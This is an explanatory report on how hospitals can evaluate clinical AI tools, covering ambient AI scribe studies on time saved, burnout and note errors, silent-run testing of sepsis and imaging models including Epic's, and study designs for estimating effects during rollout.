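The six-system study enrolled 451 clinicians and analysed 263 (58%). Of the 873 clinicians who joined the Mass General Brigham pilot, 265 (30.4%) answered both the first survey and the one at 42 days, and 192 (22.0%) answered both the first survey and the one at 84 days. Emory had 557 participants, but the team could match the before and after replies of only 62 (11.1%).

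Emory asked how documentation affected well-being but did not measure burnout, so the study's fall in burnout from 51% to 29% comes from Mass General Brigham alone. At 42 days, 265 of the 873 people there replied, and 78 of them were burned out. Depending on how many of the others were burned out, the rate among all 873 could have been from 9% to 79%. You et al. warn that enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply, and that their findings may show a "best-case scenario".

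Two studies compared users with non-users and measured time from record-system logs, but neither measured burnout. Pearlman and colleagues weighted the Chicago non-users so that, as a group, they resembled the users. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) covered five academic health systems, including Mass General Brigham and Emory. It compared the change among 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe with the change among 6,772 who did not.

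Two randomised trials measured both time and burnout. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a team led by Paul Lukac at UCLA Health assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes for two months. In Wisconsin's stepped-wedge trial, each of the 66 participants started using Abridge's scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, chosen at random. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the team chose this design because the hospital could not give the scribe to everyone at once. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the main estimates.

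The table sets out the results. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and a minus sign means less time or less exhaustion.

| Study | Design | Time | Burnout or exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* | Survey before and after 30 days | After-hours documentation, by clinicians' own estimate: −0.90 hours (standard error 0.19) | Burned out: 51.9% before, 38.8% after |
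| You and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Survey before and after 42 days | No logged times | Burned out: 50.6% before, 29.4% after |
| Pearlman and colleagues | Users against weighted non-users | Notes, per visit: −15.9% (−21.2 to −10.4). After hours: no clear change | Not measured |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Change in users against change in non-users | Documentation, per 8 scheduled hours: −16.0 minutes (−18.3 to −13.7). After hours: −3.1 minutes (−6.8 to +0.5) | Not measured |
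| UCLA trial, Nabla | Randomised trial | Time per note: −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | Exhaustion, 0 to 4: −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| UCLA trial, DAX | Randomised trial | Time per note: −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | Exhaustion, 0 to 4: −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Wisconsin trial | Randomised stepped-wedge trial | Notes, per day: −0.36 hours (−0.55 to −0.17). After hours, per day: −0.50 hours (−0.90 to −0.09) | Exhaustion and detachment, 1 to 5: −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.25) |

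### Time saved

Most studies that logged time found that clinicians with a scribe spend somewhat less time on notes. The saving is smaller than many users describe, and often smaller still when compared with a control group. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that, in the trial's raw figures, Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, while physicians without a scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds over the same two months. In a simple before-and-after study, all 41 seconds would have looked like the scribe's effect.

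The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which the same thing happened. Average time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users, so it fell by about 12 seconds more per visit among users.

Survey and log results differ most on work after hours. Clinicians in the six-system survey estimated that they had cut it by almost an hour. The logs in Chicago and in the JAMA study showed no clear change overall, although some of the alternative analyses by Rotenstein and colleagues did find a decrease. These were different groups of clinicians, so the gap does not prove that anyone misremembered, but it is a reason for a buyer to check logs before accepting a claim that scribes reduce after-hours work.

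Logs can also give distorted estimates. The Wisconsin trial found that after-hours work fell by half an hour a day, but Afshar and Baumann traced part of this to extreme values that arose when the team converted the logs to a standard eight-hour day. When they removed the top 3% of observations, the estimated saving fell to 0.19 hours, with an interval from 0.38 hours saved to no saving. A similar check barely changed the estimate for time in notes.

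A press release can blur such distinctions. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that the scribe reduced documentation by 30 minutes a day. According to the summary by Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), time spent on notes fell by 21 minutes. The 30 minutes was the fall in after-hours work, which is the less reliable of the two results.

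The Chicago estimate for note time is larger than either UCLA estimate, but the lack of randomisation is only one possible reason. Chicago used a different product, and its clinicians used it in 48% of visits, compared with 33.5% for DAX and 29.5% for Nabla at UCLA. Pearlman and colleagues also left out people who signed up and never used the scribe, which tends to make a tool look better. Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone who got access, so their figure is closer to the result a hospital gets when some of its licences go unused.

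In the JAMA study, clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. People who find a scribe helpful use it more often, so making everyone use it more may not save as much time per clinician. A few clinicians can account for most of the use. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes one emergency department where the top 10% of users accounted for 70.5% of all visits with a scribe.

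The time saved also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. In another emergency department in that review, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for each adult patient with an AI scribe, and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A hospital that replaces human scribes may save money while its doctors spend longer on notes. UW Health cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 as it expanded its AI scribe, and its human scribe costs fell by $4.4 million.

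### Burnout

The surveys and the trials both suggest that burnout falls when clinicians use AI scribes. The share of participants above the burnout cut-off fell by about 21 percentage points in both the Wisconsin trial (from 56.1% to 35.4%) and the Mass General Brigham survey (from 50.6% to 29.4%). The two teams used the same instrument and equivalent cut-offs, since 2.33 on Wisconsin's scale of 1 to 5 corresponds to 1.33 on a scale of 0 to 4.

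That match supports the survey less than it seems to. The Wisconsin percentages fit 37 of 66 people before and 23 of 65 after, so they appear to be simple counts. The estimate based on random assignment is the average improvement of 0.44 points. UCLA found smaller improvements in exhaustion, of 0.23 and 0.32 points on a scale of the same width, and the interval for Nabla just includes no effect. Total Mini-Z scores rose by 2.69 points with Nabla (1.14 to 4.23) and 2.83 with DAX (1.28 to 4.37). The UCLA team says its burnout results need confirmation in larger trials because burnout was not the main outcome.

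Burnout in the six-system survey fell by about a quarter, from 51.9% to 38.8%, but the odds ratio of 0.26 (0.13 to 0.54) can also be misread as a three-quarters reduction. When a condition is common, odds ratios usually make a change look larger than percentages do. The statistical model probably added to the gap by estimating the change in odds for an individual clinician instead of for the group.

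At UCLA, burnout improved even among DAX users, who saved no measurable time. Their exhaustion scores improved at least as much as those of Nabla users. Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the modest time savings in the study's logs are also unlikely to account fully for the falls in burnout that earlier studies reported.

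One explanation is that a scribe makes the work easier without making it much shorter. A surgeon at Mass General Brigham found it a nuisance to copy and edit the drafts, but much less tiring than writing a note from scratch hours after the visit. Another is that clinicians expected a scribe to help and answered accordingly. The trials cannot separate these explanations, because their burnout scores come from questionnaires and the participants knew whether they had a scribe. The ISRCTN registry lists a secondary analysis of the UCLA trial as unmasked.

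Blinding would be very hard, since a doctor can see whether a draft note has appeared. Random assignment does not stop people from answering in line with their hopes. Those waiting for a scribe may also be disappointed and rate their work more harshly, which would make the scribe look better. Neither trial recruited reluctant users. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the UCLA paper, states that the team found its participants through leaders' referrals and departmental emails. The Wisconsin team required participants to be willing to use the scribe, but it avoided non-response, since participants completed 99.7% of the surveys.

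Some results count against the idea that the improvement is only politeness or novelty. In Wisconsin, the effect did not fade during the 24 weeks. At Mass General Brigham, burnout fell, but professional fulfilment and the intention to leave showed no clear change. If users had simply wanted to please, all three would probably have improved. The Wisconsin trial also found only a small rise in fulfilment, 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). That interval excludes zero, but the team had set a stricter threshold because it had two main outcomes, and this result missed it.

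A hospital could strengthen the evidence by tracking resignations, sick leave and cuts in working hours. Clinicians would still know who had a scribe, but these outcomes do not depend on how clinicians answer a survey. Measuring them would require a longer study, because few people resign within two months.

Results may also differ in other settings. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis with 13 studies of scribes, reports two prediction intervals for burnout, which are ranges in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall. Both include the possibility of no effect. Two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot, account for most of that research, so a hospital considering another vendor has less evidence to rely on.

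More trials are being published, but not all are designed to show whether using a scribe is better than not using one, which is a buyer's first question. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomised 160 volunteers in a crossover trial of two scribes. A trial in which everyone uses both products can help a hospital choose between them, but it shows less clearly what either achieves compared with no scribe.

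### Errors in the notes

Time logs and satisfaction scores don't measure whether a note is correct. A doctor who signs every draft without reading it will save a lot of time and may be very satisfied, even if the drafts contain errors.

Someone has to check an AI scribe's drafts to find its errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot in which 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, used a scribe and graded a sample of its drafts. Of the 356 graded drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, and 11.5% contained invented information. Another 9.3% included something from the conversation that did not belong in the note or attributed it to the wrong person.

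The physicians rated most errors as mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes.

These were errors in drafts, and a careful doctor will catch many of them. But in a larger set of 960 notes, doctors left 14.9% unedited. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the graded sample, about 0.8% of all notes, or 1 in 125, would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The true share of signed notes with such an error could be lower, because doctors are more likely to edit a bad draft, or higher, because a doctor who edits a note may still miss the error.

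The grading probably missed some errors too. The physicians judged drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and could overlook errors in details they had forgotten. Most graded fewer than the 20 drafts the team had asked for, despite repeated reminders. But entering a grade took a median of only 38 seconds, so a hospital could use a similar method in its own pilot.

The trials measured errors less directly. UCLA asked physicians how often they came across clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer for both products was close to "occasionally". Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common problems, and physicians reported one mild safety event. Physicians used the two scribes in about 15,000 visits during that trial. If scribe errors harmed a patient once in 5,000 visits, the researchers could expect about three cases, and would learn of them only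 if someone noticed and reported them.

The Wisconsin team used a language model to grade 7,966 notes on a five-point scale, and the notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. These averages suggest that most notes are good, but a few dangerous notes among thousands would hardly change them.

Published error rates can differ widely because researchers count different things. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, who found invented content in 1.47% of sentences in notes generated by language models and judged 44% of those inventions significant. The 11.5% at Davis is a share of whole notes. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would give a 20-sentence note about a 26% chance of containing at least one invention.

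How much clinicians edit an AI scribe's drafts is easy to measure, but the result is hard to interpret. In an outpatient evaluation, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58% of drafts unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or clinicians may have stopped reading them closely. A hospital can find out which only by checking some of the unedited notes against a recording or transcript of the visit.

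### What a good survey can support

A good survey can show that the people who replied find a scribe easy to use, feel less burdened and want to keep it. It can also show where the scribe works poorly. In comments, users at Mass General Brigham and Emory described poor results in children's check-ups, psychiatry and visits in Spanish. A hospital could use such comments to decide who should get a licence first. Reports of harm deserve follow-up even when few people reply, because one credible case shows that a problem can occur, but a lack of such reports is weak evidence of safety.

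A survey cannot establish how many minutes a scribe saves, how often its notes are wrong or whether patients benefit. If a scribe is meant only to make paperwork less tiring, good survey results and a check of the notes may give a buyer most of the information they need. Surveys are much less useful for judging decision-support tools, because the main claim for those tools concerns patients' care. This applies to AI Consult, whose Kenyan users also answered a questionnaire.

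Surveys are more useful alongside measurements that do not depend on users' impressions. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey at the Californian health system Sutter Health with logged times. The survey and the measurements may still cover different people. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) had editing data from 1,295 clinicians but paired survey replies from only 177, all of whom had fully adopted the scribe.

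Before relying on a survey, a buyer should be able to find the following in the report:

- how many people got the tool, how many received the survey, and how many answered both before and after
- how the organisers chose the participants, and how those who replied differed from those who did not
- the exact questions, with average scores as well as the share above any cut-off
- how long people had used the tool, and in what share of their visits
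- the results for every question, including those that did not improve
- who ran the survey, who paid for it, and whether managers or the vendor could see individual answers

A survey's response rate is worth checking by hand. *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings* (Schreier, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed users of a record-search tool made by Google and the software company MEDITECH, which employed most of the authors. The paper gives response rates of 73% and 57% for 94 and 73 replies from 176 users, but those replies are only 53% and 41% of 176. The higher rates fit a denominator of 128, the number of people who had agreed to take part in the research. After launch, 91% of those who answered said the tool felt faster than the old system, but only 18 people answered that question both before and after launch.

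## Testing on local records and in a silent run

A hospital can measure a decision-support tool's accuracy on its own patients before any clinician sees the output. It first runs the tool on stored records, then on live data in a silent run. Neither test affects patients' care, and both can reveal faults that would not show up in a vendor's figures from other hospitals.

Teams run silent tests in very different ways. A review found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), a paper on testing AI for pathology slides. No formal guidelines exist for such tests, and some of the teams reported measures of little clinical use, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The researchers who led the review are now drafting guidance.

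### The procedure

Until that guidance appears, a hospital can follow these steps:

1. Write down which patients the tool is for, at what point in their care it will run, who will get the output and what they should do with it. Record the exact version and leave it unchanged until the test ends.
2. Set the pass marks, such as the lowest acceptable sensitivity and the most alerts that staff can handle in a day.
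3. Run the tool on past local records that nobody used to build or adjust it.
4. Run it silently on live cases, through the same data feeds it would use after launch.
5. Have clinicians judge a random sample of cases, including some that the tool did not flag.
6. Compare the results across groups of patients, sites and types of equipment.

Some models depend on information that exists only after a doctor has suspected a disease and ordered tests, so the point in care at which they are used matters. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) advises restricting such models to patients whose condition clinicians have already recognised.

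A team has to set pass marks before it sees the results, or it can choose whichever threshold makes the tool look best. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) also recommends naming a clinical and a technical owner for each decision to proceed, and having a way to reverse that decision.

### Sensitivity, predictive value and calibration

Suppose two hospitals each test the same sepsis alert on 10,000 patients. Sepsis develops in 5% of patients at the first hospital and 1% at the second. At both, the alert flags 60% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it.

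| | Hospital with 5% sepsis | Hospital with 1% sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 100 |
| – flagged | 300 | 60 |
| – missed | 200 | 40 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| – flagged by mistake | 950 | 990 |
| – correctly not flagged | 8,550 | 8,910 |
| Sensitivity | 300 / 500 = 60% | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Specificity | 8,550 / 9,500 = 90% | 8,910 / 9,900 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 300 / 1,250 = 24% | 60 / 1,050 = 5.7% |

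**Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. **Specificity** is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

Sensitivity is the same in both hospitals, but predictive value is much lower in the second, which has a fifth as many cases to find and slightly more patients to flag by mistake. Staff there would review 17 or 18 patients to find one case, compared with about four in the first hospital. For a sensitivity *s*, a specificity *c* and a disease rate *d*:

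positive predictive value = *s* × *d* / (*s* × *d* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*))

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups of patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of patients under 34 and 7.0% of those over 69. Yet predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was higher in the younger group, at 22.9% against 13.7%, because the alert wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of younger patients without sepsis, compared with 32% of older ones. The alert also caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67% in the older group. A hospital therefore has to measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive value on its own patients.

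**Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a tool gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should develop the condition. An alert that gave every flagged patient in the table a 24% risk would be right on average in the first hospital but would overstate the risk about fourfold in the second. A tool can have a high AUC because it ranks patients well, even when its predicted risks are badly wrong.

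The number of cases limits how precise these figures can be. A sensitivity of 60% measured on 100 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. If 1% of a hospital's patients have the disease, it needs 10,000 patients to collect 100 cases.

### From past records to live cases

Testing on past records takes fewer resources than a silent run, and a bad result can make the silent run unnecessary. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for heavy bleeding after childbirth that had performed well in development. Its AUC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries in outside data, and refitting it to local data raised this to 0.75. A hospital that refits a model needs to test it on separate records, because results on the records used for refitting will overstate its performance.

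A silent run also tests the model with the hospital's real data pipeline, including its delays, gaps and odd formats. The kidney ultrasound model did badly in its silent run mainly because its original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. It classified every kidney as obstructed, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Adding the child's age and the affected side to the model barely helped, but saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.85.

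A tool sometimes produces no output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes three models used in Montreal to read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. Of 607 jobs over about six weeks, 92 failed because the retrieved files contained no images of the right kind. An accuracy figure based only on completed jobs would leave out these failures, so a hospital should count them separately.

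Someone also has to decide which patients really had the condition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of hidden scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. Across the definitions, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. The team checked 35 patient records by hand to confirm that its database searches applied the definitions correctly. Clinicians who do such checks should not see the tool's output, which could sway their judgement.

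Evaluators can also use hidden output to see which alerts a comparison group would have received, as Penda Health in Kenya did in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

### Subgroups and pass marks

The kidney team set its alert threshold aiming for 90% sensitivity, because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful. In the second silent run, the corrected model's sensitivity exceeded 90% for both sexes, each side of the body and every make of ultrasound machine.

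Some of those groups were very small. Sensitivity was 100% in girls, but only six of the obstructed kidneys belonged to girls. A model that catches 61% of obstructions would still catch all six about 5% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model works in girls.

Bellibatlu and colleagues address this problem by allowing a verdict of inconclusive as well as pass or fail. A group with too few cases counts as unproven, and the hospital can extend the silent run or restrict the tool to patients for whom there is evidence. They also check how much the results depend on the threshold. In one large set of diabetes records, moving the threshold changed the decision for up to 49% of patients.

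### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a major supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on past records from 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre. The model's AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

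The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the patients with sepsis whom it flagged were already getting treatment. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 were flagged by the model and had not been treated promptly by clinicians.

Singh traced the gap between the two AUC figures to the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh considered this definition less meaningful to hospitals and patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

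Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems and found that it performed better than the first version at every site. The main evaluations, compared in the table, used different sepsis definitions and thresholds, so small differences between rows mean little.

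| Evaluation | Version and data | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2021 | First version, past records | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Second version, locally trained, in live use | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (fixed by the team) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Second version, locally trained, silent run | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
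| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | Second version, not locally trained, silent run | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version ranks patients much better than the first did at Michigan in 2021, but most of its alerts are still false. At Mass General Brigham, no threshold gave a predictive value above 50%. The score looks like a percentage, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

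Hospitals cannot rely on each other's alert thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory needed 37. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which excluded about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

Wong and colleagues collected their data after the alerts had gone live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alert can make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. A silent run avoids this problem. The team found no change in the rate of sepsis after the alerts went live, which suggests that the effect was small.

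Even in a silent run, the result depends on what the evaluators count. The AUCs in the table are calculated per hospital stay. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. When they instead evaluated the scores hour by hour, as clinicians would see them, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from six to 24.

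Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this because they found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. But in the Tufts data, the same mute lowered the hour-by-hour AUC to 0.53, little better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms triggered the mute, which then blocked later warnings for patients who went on to develop sepsis. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore also apply the mute in its silent run.

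Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A buyer should therefore ask which version any published figure describes.

### Judging free text

A hospital can score a sepsis alert automatically once it knows who had sepsis, but a language model's summary or advice usually has no single correct wording, so someone has to read it to score it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests silent runs for high-risk features, which give reviewers real outputs to check.

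The reviewers should read a random sample of everything the tool produced, because ratings can mislead when clinicians choose what to rate. In Montreal, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports and approved 78.1% of those. Kadoury and colleagues warn that this approval rate is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy, because clinicians look more often at flagged and disputed cases. A hospital may also want extra examples of rare but dangerous situations, such as dosing in kidney failure, and should report those separately so that they do not distort the overall error rate.

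The reviewers need a written definition of a serious error before they start. Two clinicians can then independently check each output against the patient's record or a recording of the visit, and a third can settle disagreements. If the first two often disagree, the definition needs revising before anyone relies on the error rate.

The error rate that the hospital wants to rule out determines the size of the sample. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of outputs contain a serious error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs would be:

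0.99^*n*

If a tool makes serious errors in 1% of its outputs, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* outputs is 0.99^*n*^. This chance falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so 299 outputs without a serious error would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A plan that allows one error needs 473 outputs, and a plan that allows two needs 628. When reviewers find no errors, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3/*n*. Sixty outputs without an error therefore rule out only rates above about 5%, while ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

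The hospital has to fix the sample size and the allowed number of errors in advance. If it keeps adding outputs until the tool passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so 300 notes from three doctors are weaker evidence than 300 from a hundred.

### Certifying cases for automatic acceptance

A confidence bound can also help decide which outputs need no human review. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The same model then scored whether the evidence was sufficient to support a diagnosis, without seeing the one it had proposed. The system would accept the top-scoring half of cases automatically and send the rest to clinicians.

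The team fixed the score threshold on a sample of 120 to 300 local cases. It certified the accepted group only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of correct diagnoses was at least 95%. In a sample of 300, the accepted half contains 150 cases. By the team's formula, the group would pass with three wrong diagnoses but fail with four, so the model must get 98% of those cases right to be certified at 95%.

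On 551 cases of seven common acute conditions, the model was right in 84% of cases overall and 98.9% of cases in the accepted half. It passed 196 of 200 simulated certifications. On 274 cases from many specialties, it failed all 200 simulated certifications, even after the team lowered the pass mark to 90%.

Missing information could also make the method fail. Among 181 patients with liver cancer, accuracy in the accepted half fell from 98.9% to 84.6% when the team removed the scan reports. Taking the consensus of five runs had helped with cases of abdominal pain, but it did not solve this problem because the model kept repeating the same wrong diagnosis.

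These were simulations on old records, and an AI model judged most of the diagnoses against reference answers. Qiu and colleagues warn that certification before launch cannot replace monitoring for errors afterwards, and that one hospital's threshold cannot be used at another. In their liver data, accuracy in the accepted group fell as a rarer type of cancer became more common. The same could happen at a hospital after certification, and the hospital would notice only by sampling again after release.

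### What a silent run cannot reveal

A silent run cannot show how clinicians will respond to the output, and their response can depend on their training. Kadoury and colleagues describe a study in which a model that assesses the right side of the heart raised cardiologists' accuracy from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%.

A silent run cannot show whether patients benefit. The one at Mass General Brigham showed that an alert would have fired a median of 3.4 hours before the onset of sepsis, but not whether staff would have used those hours to start treatment. A silent run also cannot measure the harm from unnecessary tests and antibiotics after false alarms.

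Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with Epic's model. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert went live than before. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who had become more aware of sepsis may have begun to record milder cases. That would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alert prevented no deaths.

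## Estimating a tool's effect during rollout

Once a tool goes live after a silent run, a hospital can compare care with and without it. It is hard to estimate what would have happened over the same period without the tool. The five common designs below make this estimate in different ways, and the later ones generally rest on weaker assumptions.

### Before and after

The simplest design compares the same clinicians before and after launch. Suppose users of an AI scribe spent 90 minutes a day on documentation before they got it and 80 minutes afterwards. The estimated effect is a 10-minute reduction, which is correct only if documentation time would otherwise have stayed at 90 minutes.

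Many things besides the tool can change documentation time. Winter brings more patients, a new note template may arrive in the same month, and staff get faster with practice. Hospitals, like the clinicians who join a pilot, may also turn to a tool when a problem is at its worst. The problem is then likely to ease even without the tool, an effect called regression to the mean.

A hospital can look for these problems by plotting its monthly figures for at least a year before launch. If documentation time was already falling, or if the launch followed a sudden peak, the scribe probably did not cause all of the later drop. The hospital can also track a measure the scribe should not affect, such as time spent on prescriptions. If that falls as much as time spent on notes, the cause is probably something else.

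### Users and non-users

Non-users can show how much would have changed without the tool. Suppose that users' daily documentation time fell from 90 minutes to 80, while non-users' fell from 90 to 86 over the same period. The apparent saving is then 6 minutes instead of 10.

Users often differ from non-users before they adopt the tool, as the volunteers in the scribe pilots did. Analysts can match each user with non-users who have the same specialty and workload, or give more weight to the non-users who most resemble the users. Both methods assume that the records contain every important difference between the groups. They fail if users are, say, more motivated or faster typists, because hospitals rarely record such things. Analysts can check for this problem by comparing the matched groups in a period before anyone had the tool, when the tool could not have caused any gap between them.

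Another error is to define the groups by something that happens later, as in the non-randomised trial that linked the Korean alert DeepCARS to 35% lower mortality. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that 2,906 ward patients triggered an alert. The 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of the alert formed the AI-guided group, and the rest formed the usual-care group. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of the AI-guided group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the usual-care group (about 31).

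With these definitions, a patient who had a cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would fall into the usual-care group. Every patient in the AI-guided group had gone without an arrest until staff responded. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. With so few arrests, a handful of early ones could account for much of the difference. Analysts can test for the bias by counting arrests only from 24 hours after the alert in both groups and excluding patients who had one earlier. If the benefit shrinks sharply, the bias produced part of it.

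### Difference-in-differences

This design compares the change among users with the change among non-users:

(80 − 90) − (86 − 90) = −6 minutes

Difference-in-differences gives the same answer as the simple comparison after launch only because both groups started at 90 minutes. If the non-users had gone from 84 minutes to 80, both groups would have ended at 80, and the simple comparison would have shown no saving. Difference-in-differences would still give a saving of 6 minutes, because it allows the groups to start at different levels.

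Comparing the change among users with the change among non-users assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If the users had also taken a course on the record system, their time might have fallen by 8 minutes anyway, and the scribe's true effect would be only 2 minutes. The method can also underestimate an effect if users share their new templates with colleagues who lack the scribe, because the non-users then improve too.

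Analysts usually check whether the two groups' outcomes moved in parallel before launch. They can also rerun the analysis as if the tool had arrived six months early, which should show no effect. Neither check can detect an event that affected only one group at launch, such as the course.

The control group can also be patients whom a programme does not target. *Impact of the Medicare hospital readmissions reduction program on vulnerable populations* uses this approach to evaluate a US programme to reduce repeat admissions. Readmissions fell by 1.8 percentage points among heart attack patients, whom the programme covered, and by 0.5 points among patients with gastrointestinal conditions, whom it did not. The estimated effect was therefore a reduction of about 1.3 points.

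### Staggered introduction

Large organisations rarely launch a tool at every site on the same day, so analysts can compare sites that have the tool with those still waiting for it, and each site with its own past. This assumes that the launch order is unrelated to how results would have changed without the tool. The comparisons fail if the best-prepared sites go first, or if other reforms are introduced along with the tool.

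Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, introduced an alert for deteriorating ward patients in this way. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is a study of its launch in 19 Californian hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. Software scored patients every hour and flagged those with at least an 8% risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely and contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the doctor.

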